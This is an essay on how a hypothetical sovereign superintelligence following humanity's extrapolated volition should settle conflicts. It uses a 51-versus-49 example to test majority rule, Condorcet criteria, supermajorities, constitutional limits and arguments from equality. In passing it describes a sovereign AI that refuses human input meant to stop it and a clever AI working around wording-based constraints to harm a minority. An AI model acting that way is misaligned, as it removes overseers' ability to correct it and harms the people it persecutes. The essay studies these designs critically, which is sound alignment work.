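# Majority, Minority or Halt: How a Superintelligent AI Should Act When People's Extrapolated Preferences Conflict

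## What a sovereign AI is asked to do with human disagreement

A superintelligent AI is a hypothetical system that far surpasses people in nearly every kind of reasoning. Some proposals would have it act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, instead of on what they ask for today. Even then, two groups might want incompatible things. The system could side with the larger group, weigh how strongly each side feels, look for a bargain between them, protect each person from the rest, or stop. Choosing among these options is a problem in ethics and in social choice theory, the study of procedures that turn many people's preferences into one decision.

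### From one person's wish to humanity's

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained extrapolated volition with an example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses A and asks for it, but the diamond is in B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more the person they wish to be.

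The last condition covers cases that extra information alone would not settle. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred hates Steve and has invented the danger, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky grants that this extrapolation goes further from the present Fred than the one about the boxes, where Fred would agree at once if somebody told him where the diamond was. A long enough extrapolation might produce wishes that Fred could not understand today.

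Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence act on what the extrapolated volitions of everyone now alive agree on. *Aligned to whom?*, a recent restatement from *If Anyone Builds It*, defends including everyone now alive as the obvious default on which people who disagree about much else could settle, but does not claim that it is ideal. Animals would count to the extent that living people, once better informed, cared about them.

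Agreement in this sense comes in degrees and depends on both how many people want something and how strongly they want it. Where agreement is missing, the AI should mostly not intervene. Yudkowsky's later outline, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says the AI should stop a rogue machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that, but should not interfere with pizza toppings, because people don't generally agree on them.

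Yudkowsky had reasons to expect a good deal of agreement. Some disputes rest on different guesses about facts and would end if people shared the same knowledge. Others rest on poor reasoning, or on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that mutual hatreds would cancel out in the total, while the wishes of people who love everyone would add up.

Extrapolation does not guarantee agreement. A moral dispute may have no correct answer, unlike the dispute in Arbital's analogy, where two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree to let an AI settle the matter by sound methods of inference. Yudkowsky concedes in the same entry that people probably do not all carry the same implicit moral questions. The essay *time to think about asi constitutions* calls CEV's assumptions about convergence and coherence "rather strong". In 2004 Yudkowsky considered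 a case in which humanity splits into coherent blocs of 80% and 20%, and the larger bloc votes to disenfranchise the smaller. He called this outcome, in which the conflict remains even after extrapolation is complete, "a real possibility" under his own proposal.

### An AI that nobody can overrule

How much a conflict between people's extrapolated preferences matters depends on what kind of AI acts on them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several kinds in *Superintelligence*, as summarised in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out one command and waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly towards very long-range objectives, and people have far less continuing say in what it does.

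Here a sovereign AI is one that pursues an open-ended goal on its own judgement and that nobody can overrule once it runs. The debate about CEV needs this narrow meaning because, as the same post points out, the word "sovereign" taken literally would also fit a modest machine that does an office job without supervision. Yudkowsky describes a sovereign AI of the narrower kind in *AGI Ruin*, a "CEV-style Sovereign" whose goal is exactly what people's extrapolated selves want and which accepts no human input meant to stop it. He contrasts it with a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. He thinks the sovereign kind is out of reach for a first attempt, so asking what it should do with disagreement assumes that somebody has already solved a very hard engineering problem.

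Parliaments, which also act for people who disagree and often give majorities their way, are a misleading comparison for a sovereign AI. Thomas Cederborg, who has written a series of critiques of proposals like CEV, explains why in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). Familiar voting criteria come from a setting in which people elect others to posts with limited powers, under formal and informal checks. Nobody in that setting can suddenly start oppressing 49% of the population without consequences or risk. A narrow majority that barely cares about persecuting the others will not vote for a policy that leads to civil war.

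A sovereign AI removes that restraint. The losing side has no means of resisting its choice, and the winners need not pay for police, serve in an army or fear revenge. An AI instructed to act on the majority's preference would do so even if that preference were weak. If it were instructed to carry out a compromise instead, it could enforce terms that two distrustful groups could never enforce on each other.

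Defeat in a parliament is also usually temporary. Governments fall and new majorities repeal old laws, so today's winners have some reason to treat the opposition as they would want to be treated after losing power. Yudkowsky describes a point at which the AI is "irrevocably in motion" and its programmers have no further special role. His design does allow the AI to replace its own rules if humanity's extrapolated volitions favour a change, so the outcome need not be permanent. But an outvoted minority would have to seek any such change through the same process in which it had just lost, and the majority might use an early decision to exclude it for good.

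### What the conflict can be about

People can want incompatible things in quite different ways, and a remedy for one conflict may be useless for another.

The most familiar conflicts are over resources. Two people want the same land, energy or computing power for their own lives, and neither cares what the other does with the rest. A superintelligence might make these conflicts much less pressing by making everyone rich. A commenter on the Arbital entry accepts this for people who mainly want happy, normal lives.

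The commenter adds that many people have preferences about the world beyond their own lives. Somebody may want all animals protected, or want nobody anywhere to keep artificial minds as slaves. The commenter argues that these wishes almost inevitably compete, since fulfilling any of them takes resources. Greater wealth does less to resolve these conflicts than conflicts over land or energy, because a person who wants slavery abolished everywhere gains little from owning a large estate without slaves.

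Other preferences are about what is done to particular people. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt heretics as much as possible. They want the suffering itself and are not threatening it to gain something else. Giving each side more resources or its own territory would not resolve the conflict, because the fanatics would still want the heretics to suffer.

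People can have preferences about another person without being cruel. Cederborg also describes Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everybody else wants the AI to change him so that he stops liking it. The AI could do this without side effects, and nobody considers it a violation of Dave's rights. All parties agree on everything else, including how much each of them should own, so the only question left is whose wishes about Dave should count.

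Real disputes would mix these elements. One rule that Yudkowsky feared his 80% bloc might adopt would let anyone with computing power create and torture innocent sentient beings. The 20% who object are not the victims, so for them the conflict is over how the world should be. If the majority then votes to disenfranchise the objectors, or to make them grow into different people, the conflict is also over what is done to them.

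### Aggregation rules and baselines

An aggregation rule turns many people's preferences into one choice. Majority votes and coin tosses between two favourites are both examples. Arbital describes a case in which two people ask for juice and a helper can bring only one kind. The helper should look for a safe juice that both like. If there is none, the helper should find one that one person likes and the other feels lukewarm about, and use something like a coin toss to decide who wins. The stakes are low enough that losing the toss hardly matters.

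An AI that tries to do what humanity wants still needs a rule for resolving disagreements. Cederborg points out that extrapolating a group differs from extrapolating one person. Fred already wants things and can object if somebody misreads him, but billions of people who disagree cannot object as a group until somebody has fixed a way of resolving their disagreements, and they disagree about that too. Different rules, each of which may sound reasonable, yield different versions of "what humanity wants" from the same population. Choosing the rule is therefore part of the moral problem, and reading people's minds more accurately would not by itself settle which rule to use.

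Any judgement about gains and losses also needs a baseline. This can mean the outcome against which gains and losses are measured or the outcome that follows if no agreement is reached, and the word is often used in both senses at once. Yudkowsky remarks that the programmers can call off the launch at any point before the last decision and leave humanity no worse off than before, using a world in which nobody starts the AI as his baseline.

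A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off than the baseline. The term comes from economics and describes changes that no one has a selfish reason to oppose. Cederborg doubts that an AI acting on a whole planet could ever find one. He argues that in a large enough population, every conceivable action makes things worse for someone, and so does inaction. The claim about inaction depends on the baseline. Inaction can make people worse off than they are today, or than they would be under some other plan, but it makes nobody worse off if the baseline is inaction itself.

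### A population of 51 and 49

In this invented example, a sovereign AI acts for 100 people, split into groups of 51 and 49. Members of each group share the same extrapolated preferences. The larger group is therefore a solid majority, a group of more than half the population whose members all rank the options the same way. The AI can take one of three options or halt. The table gives each person's gain or loss relative to halting.

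| Choice | Each of the 51 | Each of the 49 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Option A, severe case | +10 | −100 |
| Option A, mild case | +10 | −1 |
| Option B, a shared plan | +9 | +8 |
| Option C | +2 | +10 |
| Halting | 0 | 0 |

Option A is the larger group's favourite and option C the smaller group's. A has two versions, and the AI faces only one of them at a time. In the severe case, A does something terrible to the 49, such as persecuting them; in the mild case, it causes them a small nuisance. Harms far out of proportion to gains are a recurring concern in this debate. In a 2023 note on the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky considers opponents who can do 100 units of harm with resources that would yield at most one unit of benefit in friendly hands. The severe case is less lopsided, since each member of one group loses 100 and each member of the other gains 10.

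The 51 rank A first, then B, then C, and put halting last. The 49 rank C first, then B, then halting, and put A last. These rankings are the same in the severe and mild cases, so ballots that recorded only the order of preference would be identical in both. Options B and C are Pareto improvements over halting. Option A is not, because even in the mild case it leaves 49 people slightly worse off. Each of the 51 would lose one point in a move from A to B.

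The example rests on several simplifying assumptions. The extrapolation is perfect, as in Cederborg's thought experiments, so the conflict does not come from misreading anyone. One point represents the same amount of benefit or harm for every person, although people dispute whether such comparisons make sense, and some aggregation rules don't need them. Halting is possible and harmless, and the AI has no options beyond those in the example.

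Which option should the AI take? If it would otherwise take option A, would it be better to halt?

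## Majority rule applied to extrapolated preferences

In the population of 51 and 49, the larger group outvotes the smaller under majority rule, so the AI takes option A in both the mild and the severe case. Whether this counts against majority rule in general, or only against a crude version of it, depends on how the rule handles more than two options.

### Pairwise votes

With two options, the one with more votes wins. With three or more, a common method is to hold a separate vote on every pair. The French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet recommended this method in 1785. An option that beats every other in these votes is a Condorcet winner. A voting rule meets the Condorcet criterion if it chooses the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

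A primer from the University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government defends the criterion with an election in which Red receives 45% of first choices and the other two candidates receive 30% and 25%. Red would win if each voter named one candidate. But 55% of voters prefer Purple, one of the other two, to Red, so electing Red goes against the wishes of a majority.

In the running example, option A is the Condorcet winner. It beats B, C and halting by 51 votes to 49 each time.

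| Choice | One-on-one votes won | Total gain, severe case | Total gain, mild case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Option A | 3 | −4,390 | +461 |
| Option B | 2 | +851 | +851 |
| Option C | 1 | +592 | +592 |
| Halting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each total is the sum of everyone's gains and losses. In the severe case, A wins every vote even though it has the worst total in the table. Because the rankings are the same in both cases, a rule that uses only rankings cannot distinguish between them.

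Allowing lotteries among the options does not change the result. Scott Garrabrant's *Voting Theory Introduction* (2022) began a series of posts that led to a version of the Condorcet criterion for lotteries. Suppose three people each value leading a group at 1, following either of the others at 0, and having no leader at 0.2. Having no leader beats each candidate by two votes to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. Yet all three would do better by drawing lots, which gives each a one-in-three chance of leading. *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, by lorxus, restates the lottery version, under which an option is sure to win only if it beats every lottery as well as every single option. Having no leader fails that test, but option A passes it, because each of the 51 ranks A first and would do worse under any lottery that might select another option.

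### What May's theorem justifies

The best-known formal argument for majority rule is a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. He showed that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes. It must treat all voters alike, so that it makes no difference who cast which vote. It must treat both options alike, so that if everybody switched sides the result would switch too. Finally, extra votes for an option must never hurt it, and a single changed vote must be enough to break a tie.

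If the only choices are option A and halting, anyone who wants the AI to halt therefore has to give up one of the conditions. Equal treatment of options is a natural one to question, because under it persecuting 49 people needs no more support than leaving them alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that departing from this condition is sometimes justifiable and gives the presumption of innocence in jury trials as an example.

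May's conditions also refer only to votes, which don't show how much each voter stands to gain or lose. The same entry describes a separate argument that does consider benefits, the Rae-Taylor theorem. If each person is equally likely to favour either option and everyone has the same amount at stake, majority rule gives everyone the highest expected benefit. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, the rule that maximises the total benefit weights each person's vote in proportion to their stake. Under that rule, a choice between A and halting would produce 510 weighted votes for A and 4,900 against in the severe case, and 510 for and 49 against in the mild case. Majority rule therefore gives the better result only in the mild case.

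With more than two options, May's theorem does not single out the Condorcet criterion. Each one-on-one vote can satisfy all four conditions while the results form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Red wins under the rule that picks the option with the most first choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this rule also satisfies generalised versions of May's conditions when ballots record only first choices.

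### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose that 100 people fall into three blocs and must choose between X, Y and Z.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 people | X | Y | Z |
| 33 people | Y | Z | X |
| 33 people | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by 67 votes to 33, and Y beats Z by the same margin, but Z beats X by 66 to 34. There is no Condorcet winner, even though each person's ranking is consistent. Whichever option the AI chooses, about two thirds of the population would prefer one particular alternative. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the problem extends beyond this example. With three or more options, no method that uses only rankings can at once handle every possible set of rankings, always produce a consistent collective ranking, follow unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making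 one person a dictator.

The Condorcet criterion doesn't identify a winner in such a case, and rules that satisfy it can choose different options. Some choose from the Smith set, the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group. In the example above, the Smith set contains all three options, so it eliminates none of them. lorxus adds that an option in the set isn't necessarily good.

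How often cycles occur depends on how people's preferences are related. If every combination of rankings is equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of voters and options grow. The computer scientist Felix Brandt calls this assumption unrealistic in *Practical Preferential Voting Rules*, but writes that even under it, a Condorcet winner exists at least 82% of the time when there are four options. Small systematic departures from the assumption can make cycles much rarer. But an AI that can rearrange the world has far more than four options.

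Extrapolation might reduce cycles further. Cycles cannot occur if the options can be placed on a line, such as from low to high taxes, so that each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. The median person's favourite then wins. Some political scientists think discussion brings people closer to this pattern by getting them to see an issue along the same dimension, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that evidence from deliberative polling experiments is consistent with this. The longer thinking that extrapolation assumes might have the same effect.

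In the running example, following the median preference protects nobody from an extreme outcome. The four choices already fit on a line in the order A, B, C, halting. When a population has split into two camps, its median lies inside the larger one. Here that is the group of 51, whose favourite is A.

### Cederborg's Condorcet AI

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg uses this feature of majority rule to argue against a family of proposals. He defines a Condorcet AI as any powerful AI that acts on what billions of extrapolated people want and whose choices satisfy the Condorcet criterion or Garrabrant's lottery version of it.

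He then imagines a majority of 51% who think that, all else equal, it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Their preference is weak, but the AI can satisfy it without giving up anything else they want, so their favourite outcome includes the harm. That outcome wins a one-on-one vote by 51 to 49 against any alternative, including any lottery and an otherwise identical world in which the AI leaves the 49% alone. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet AI has to bring it about.

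The argument is valid without further facts about the voting rule. A designer cannot avoid its conclusion by switching to a more sophisticated Condorcet rule, since Condorcet rules differ only when there is no Condorcet winner.

Rules that violate the criterion can give a different result. Under the Borda count, each voter's first choice out of four receives 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the last 1. In the running example, B would win with 300 points, ahead of C with 298, A with 253 and halting with 149, because everyone ranks B second. But this protection for the 49 depends on C and halting being on the list, even though the AI would choose neither. If the AI could choose only between A and B, A would win by 151 points to 149, although nobody's opinion of either had changed.

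### What restrains majorities in ordinary politics

Cederborg's example depends heavily on the words "all else equal", and in ordinary politics all else is never equal. Persecution takes money and effort. In the running example, the 51 prefer A to B by a single point. If carrying out A took 2 points from each of them through taxes or military service, A would be worth 8 to them and B would be worth 9. They would then rank B first, and B would win by 100 votes to none. Risk can have the same effect, since a 5% chance of a civil war that would take 40 points from each member of the majority also lowers the expected value of A by 2 points.

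Once a sovereign AI removes these costs, the single point by which the 51 prefer A is enough to decide the matter.

Changing alliances restrain majorities in another way. Suppose that three equally large blocs divide 100 units of land by majority vote, and that each cares only about its own share. Two blocs agree to take 50 each and leave the third with nothing. The third can offer one of them 60 and keep 40, which both prefer. The bloc left with nothing can then make its own offer. Any division can lose to another, because two blocs can always take something from the third and share it. This cycle leaves majority rule without a winner, but it also gives the losers something to bargain with. People who expect to need their opponents' votes on another matter have a reason to treat them decently.

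A solid majority has no reason to accept such offers, because its members already agree and have enough votes to win. If an AI uses complete rankings to settle everything at once, there are also no later votes in which the majority might need help.

Courts and constitutions also limit what a majority can do. The blogger Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, describes pluralist democracy as giving people with very different beliefs "veto points" over how they are governed. The Christian majority in the United States, for example, cannot simply use the government to impose its religion on everyone else. A court can block such an attempt because officials obey its rulings, and citizens and other officials can act against those who do not. A court's ruling would bind a sovereign AI only if its designers had built obedience to courts into its goal, and it would then no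 longer be acting on the majority's preferences alone.

### How likely is a solid majority?

Cederborg's example shows what a rule would permit, but not how likely the situation is. Taken literally, the example makes an extreme assumption, that a majority agrees about everything. If people differed independently on just ten yes-or-no questions, there would be 1,024 possible sets of answers, and half the population would be unlikely to share any one of them.

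Self-interest makes such a majority even less likely. Another option might give two of the 51 an enormous estate, with nobody persecuting the 49. If those two care mainly about their own lives, they will prefer this option to A. Together with the 49 they make 51 votes, so A is no longer a Condorcet winner. A majority can hold together across everything an AI might do only if its members agree even about who among them gets what. Such agreement is hard to imagine in disputes over land or energy, where cycles seem a more likely problem than a permanent ruling bloc.

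The assumption is more plausible when people care about how the world as a whole should be. Members of a religious or moral movement might all put the same vision first and turn down any private reward for abandoning it. The convergence that CEV relies on could make such agreement more common, and convergence within two camps produces Yudkowsky's blocs of 80% and 20%. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* adds that solid majorities would matter more if many people turned out to value sharing the majority's values. An existing majority would then grow as these people adopted its values.

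A harmful result also does not require complete agreement. An option wins if 51 people rank it first, however much they disagree about the rest. If the AI decides one issue at a time, they need to agree only on that issue. A majority divided over economics, art and religion could still all dislike the same minority, and a separate vote on how to treat that minority would go against it.

Better information and longer reflection might remove most of the wish to hurt others from people's extrapolated preferences, as Yudkowsky hoped. Cederborg's case would then be rare, but majority rule would be no safer when the case did arise. Safety would depend entirely on what people turned out to want, which the designers of a sovereign AI could not be sure of before they started it.

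### Supermajorities and constitutional limits

An obvious fix is to require more than a bare majority. In an asymmetrical supermajority rule, one option is the default and any other needs, say, two thirds of the votes to replace it. With halting as the default, A fails in the running example because it has only 51 votes. B and C both pass, since all 100 people prefer each of them to halting. But the rule cannot choose between B and C, because the vote between them is again 51 to 49. If a bare majority then decides between them, the AI chooses B, which has the highest total.

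That success depends on the default. If the 49 were already being persecuted and the default were to leave things as they are, they would need 67 votes to end it. Goodin and List (2006) point out in *Special majorities rationalized* that the familiar complaint about such rules, that they have an arbitrary and conservative bias, applies only to asymmetrical ones. A symmetrical rule has no default and requires the same large majority for every option, but it often gives no verdict. If A and B were the only options, a symmetrical two-thirds rule would select neither, and the AI would still need to know what to do next.

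Any threshold short of unanimity also leaves some minority unprotected. A two-thirds requirement protects a minority of 49 in 100 but not a minority of 20, and Yudkowsky's 80% bloc would meet a three-quarters requirement too. A higher threshold protects smaller minorities but also lets them block things that nearly everyone wants, so the best threshold depends on whether overriding a minority is worse than letting it block everyone else. Under a unanimity requirement, every person has a veto, and if Cederborg is right that any action by such an AI makes somebody worse off, the AI could never leave the default.

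Constitutional limits remove some options before anyone votes. A limit that forbids persecution rules out A in the severe case. B then beats C by 51 votes to 49 and beats halting by 100 to none. With the worst option excluded, majority rule chooses the option with the best total in the table.

Writing such a limit for a sovereign AI is harder than writing one for a government. The AI would search for the permitted option that the majority likes best. If the majority wants the others to suffer, that option is likely to be the worst treatment that the wording fails to rule out. A ban on violence might leave room for isolating people or altering their minds. Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that a clever AI that wanted to hurt someone would be good at getting around constraints, so what it wants for that person matters most. Designers must also decide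 whether the limits can change. They offer little protection if the same 51% can repeal them, but making them unchangeable would make the designers' mistakes permanent too.

A limit must also distinguish the severe case from the mild one. If it forbids any loss to anyone, it blocks A in both cases and lets any one person block an option over a trivial nuisance. If it forbids only grave harm, the AI has to measure how much each of the 49 would lose, and it can't learn that from rankings.

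## Whether agreement among idealised people gives a majority authority

A constitutional limit takes some decisions away from the majority. That wrongs the majority only if it had a right to make them. People defend majority rule in ordinary politics on several grounds, but it is not obvious that any of these still holds when everyone is fully informed and an AI carries out the result.

One ground for a majority's authority is force. Vermeule's *The Force of Majority Rule* revives the Victorian lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen's view that voting is a substitute for fighting. The larger side would probably win a fight, so both sides do better if they vote instead. The minority gives way because it knows it is outnumbered, without conceding that it is wrong.

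The idea that voting replaces fighting explains why minorities obey but gives them no moral reason to. It also gives little support to a group of 51 facing a group of 49, because, as Vermeule observes, if 1,002 people fought 1,001, the tiny difference in numbers would not decide the outcome. And neither group could resist a sovereign AI, so a vote between them would not be replacing a fight.

### Majorities as evidence

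A more respectable reason to give a majority authority is that many people are more likely to be right than a few. Condorcet's jury theorem formalises this idea. Suppose that one of two options is correct and that each voter independently has the same chance, greater than one half, of choosing it. The chance that the majority is correct then rises as voters are added (keeping the total odd to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

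If three voters are each independently right 60% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 such voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

These are the chances before anyone has voted. After a vote, the strength of the evidence depends on the margin. If both options seemed equally likely to be correct beforehand, and each voter is 60% likely to be right whichever option is correct, each vote for an option multiplies the odds that it is correct by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. A result of 51 to 49 therefore gives odds of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. A unanimous vote of three people would be stronger evidence.

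Even 69% is too high if the voters' judgements are not independent. Three people who all copy the same newspaper are right only as often as the newspaper. A secret ballot does not guarantee independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence each other's votes may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts. In the running example, the 51 have identical preferences. Their agreement is informative if they each arrived at those preferences separately, but if they owe them to a common upbringing, the AI has one judgement repeated 51 times. If the same is true of the 49, the AI has one judgement on each side, and the difference in numbers is not evidence for either.

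Extrapolation makes people better informed, which should make each of them more reliable, but it also gives them the same information. A later theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, which allows for shared evidence, shows that as the number of voters grows, the majority's reliability approaches the chance that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the chance that they point neither way. If they point towards the truth 80% of the time, neither way 10% of the time and away from it 10% of the time, a majority can be right at most 85% of the time, even with billions of voters.

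The theorem also assumes that one option is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call its "main metaphysical assumption". This is easy to grant when the question is which of two farming methods will feed more people, but people who know everything relevant would already agree about that. They might still disagree about what to want, and it is controversial whether that question has a correct answer.

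### What moral realists and anti-realists can conclude

Moral realists believe that moral questions have answers that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. They can apply the jury theorem to the remaining disputes if they also believe that idealised people are more often right than wrong about morality. If people are more often wrong, a majority is less likely to be right than a single voter. Three voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 35.2% of the time, and 101 such voters do so about 2% of the time. A realist has particular reason to worry about this when the majority benefits from the answer it favours, as the 51 do from option A.

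Anti-realists deny that there are such attitude-independent answers, but some of them can still use the theorem. A constructivist might hold that a society creates its moral facts through its practices or agreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem can apply to these facts if the society settled them before the vote and independently of it.

The theorem doesn't help someone who thinks the right option is whatever extrapolated people would choose, because on that view their choice makes the option right and so can't be evidence that it is. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating moral preferences*, examines theories on which the idealised preferences of a community of advisers constitute the moral facts, and asks what those facts would be if the advisers disagreed. Such a theory needs an aggregation rule to determine which option is right, so its proponents can't defend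 majority rule by pointing out how often majorities are right.

In online discussions of CEV, some people claim that only a moral realist should expect the CEV of all humanity to output anything. A realist can expect fully informed people to discover the same moral truths. Without such truths, they argue, we have no reason to expect billions of different minds to end up with one set of values.

The claim seems too strong in both directions. Moral truths would produce agreement only if people cared about them, and an intelligent psychopath might learn that cruelty is wrong and still want to be cruel. An anti-realist can expect some agreement because people have similar bodies, needs and emotions. For example, people can object to being killed without discovering a moral fact. CEV can act on partial agreement, so it could still produce some output, though less, if people disagreed about much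 of morality.

Yudkowsky's expectations lie somewhere between the two. He doubts that any chain of moral reasoning is so compelling that anyone with an open mind would have to accept it, though he thinks CEV would find one if it existed. He expects people to settle much of morality by making decisions. He also writes that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match its output.

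### Equal respect and permanent minorities

Majority rule might be fair even if majorities are no more likely to be right. Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people who disagree in good faith but need a common decision should respect one another's opinions. Majority voting does this by giving each person's opinion as much weight as possible while weighting everyone's equally. Yudkowsky appeals to a similar idea of equality when he writes that the programmers of a superintelligence do not deserve a larger vote than anybody else.

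Majority rule gives people equal weight, but so would an AI that drew one person's ballot at random and followed it. In a population of 100, each person would have a 1% chance of deciding, and each additional supporter would raise an option's chance by one percentage point. Equal respect rules out giving each programmer ten votes, but we need a further argument to show that 51 people should win every time instead of 51% of the time.

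Waldron's argument also depends on people needing a common decision. Two groups that share a road system have to agree on which side to drive. The 51 and the 49 don't need a common decision on whether to persecute the 49, because the AI could leave them alone.

It is also unclear whether counting extrapolated preferences respects anybody's opinion in Waldron's sense, since people would hold these opinions but have not formed and argued for them. Yudkowsky accepts that between human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He thinks people are too unreliable at extrapolating each other, and too fond of interfering, to go beyond what Fred says. An AI's predictions might be far more reliable, but a person who rejects both the outcome and the AI's account of what he really wants has still not had the kind of say Waldron describes.

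In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano defends democracy on the grounds that everyone's judgement is fallible and tends to favour their own interests. He concludes that a society can treat its members as equals, in a way they can all see, only by giving each an equal say. Extrapolation would remove much of the fallibility, and with it some of the reason for holding a vote, but each group might still favour itself.

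The hardest case for arguments from equality is a minority that always loses. Suppose 100 people vote on ten questions. If the sides change from one question to the next, nearly everyone wins some votes, but if the same 49 people are outvoted every time, they win none, even though every ballot counts equally. Christiano thinks a persistent minority weakens a majority's authority even when the majority sincerely tries to treat the minority properly, because the two groups disagree about what proper treatment is and only the majority's view ever takes effect.

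### Whether numbers count

The last defence of the majority is that helping more people is better than helping fewer, which the philosopher John Taurek denied. *Taurek, numbers and probabilities* (2006) summarises his best-known example, in which six people will die without a drug. David needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs a fifth of it. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance of survival.

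Taurek's reason is that nobody suffers the combined loss. In *Should the numbers count?*, Taurek (1977) writes that "suffering is not additive in this way," noting that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's migraine. If the five die, each loses one life, as David would. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, describes this as a distinction between losses to people and losses of people. On Taurek's view, we should add up only the losses of objects. Sanders points out that this reasoning implies we should toss a coin even if the choice is between one person and ten billion.

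Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that equal concern for each person is why numbers matter. If David's death is bad and another person's is equally bad, two deaths are worse than one, even though nobody experiences both. Taurek had argued from the claim that David is permitted to save himself instead of the five. Parfit answered that people may sometimes give priority to their own lives, but that this does not show that five deaths are no worse than one.

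T. M. Scanlon tried to reach the same conclusion without adding up harms. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he considers a choice between saving one person and saving two. The single person's claim balances the claim of one of the two. If the rescuer then tosses a coin, the second person in the larger group can object that the rescuer would have done the same had she not been there. Scanlon concludes that her claim should break the tie. Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that her claim breaks the tie only in combination with the claim of the other person in her group, so Scanlon's argument still depends on adding.

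Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, accept part of Taurek's view. They think his concern for equal chances should have led him to a mixed position in which both chances and numbers matter. On such a view, a coin toss might be right for one against two but absurd for one against ten billion. With 51 against 49, the numbers are so close that equal chances would matter more than the difference in numbers.

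Settling this dispute either way would do little to support majority rule. Parfit and Scanlon defend saving the greater number when everyone faces the same loss. But in the severe case, each of the 49 would lose 100 points so that each of the 51 could gain 10. Scanlon lets extra people break ties only between claims of similar seriousness, so two additional people with small gains at stake could not outweigh the 49. Arguments that numbers count therefore support counting the people with serious claims, who may not be the majority.

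A coin toss does badly here too. If the AI tossed a coin between A and C in the severe case, each of the 49 would lose 45 points on average and each of the 51 would gain 6. Under B, each of the 49 would gain 8 for certain and each of the 51 would gain 9. Taurek's coin toss suits David's situation because the drug cannot be shared.

### Whether conflict survives extrapolation

Whether a majority has authority would matter little if fully informed people agreed. Yudkowsky defines CEV as what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". The AI is supposed to model people talking to and influencing one another, rather than predict what each would conclude alone. Yudkowsky hopes that this will include the social forces that make people kinder. He takes encouragement from history. Within living memory, many people thought racial segregation on buses was normal, and he suspects that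 some present customs will look equally bad to our descendants.

The main objection is that people start with different values. Fred can learn which box holds the diamond without gaining or losing the desire for diamonds. If one person wants a certain group to live and another wants them dead, better information will resolve the disagreement only if one of them is relying on a mistake. Someone who wants heretics killed because he thinks a god commands it may stop when he learns that no such god exists, but someone who simply hates heretics has no false belief to correct.

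Yudkowsky's account of extrapolation allows for disagreement among idealised people. He compares extrapolation to climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's current self. The AI cannot lift a person up from the summit, because it has no standard of wisdom except the ones it finds in people. This keeps the result connected to the person, but people who start with different views may still disagree after extrapolation.

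People who predict convergence tend to predict it on values like their own. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They advise him to include everybody in the extrapolation and to carry it far enough for all humanity to see the truth of Islam. He accepts the procedure but expects a different result, so at least one side's prediction must be wrong. Anyone who expects humanity to converge can test that expectation by asking which of their own important values they expect to lose.

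Growing up together could also produce agreement for bad reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says deliberation should improve people's judgement in most cases, but that it sometimes spreads misleading evidence, starts cascades of opinion or gives influence to bad leaders. If a simulated population agreed because one persuasive person spoke first, its agreement would be no better evidence than that person's opinion.

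Many philosophers have thought that what is good for a person is what an ideal adviser, a fully informed version of that person, would want for them. Loeb (1995) traces such theories to two intuitions, that a person's good must be linked to what motivates them and that informed motivations are better than uninformed ones. Both intuitions concern a person's own good. Even if they make someone's informed wishes an excellent guide to how their own life should go, they do not make those wishes a guide to how anyone else's should. The 51 need their informed wishes to have authority over other people's lives to decide what happens to the 49.

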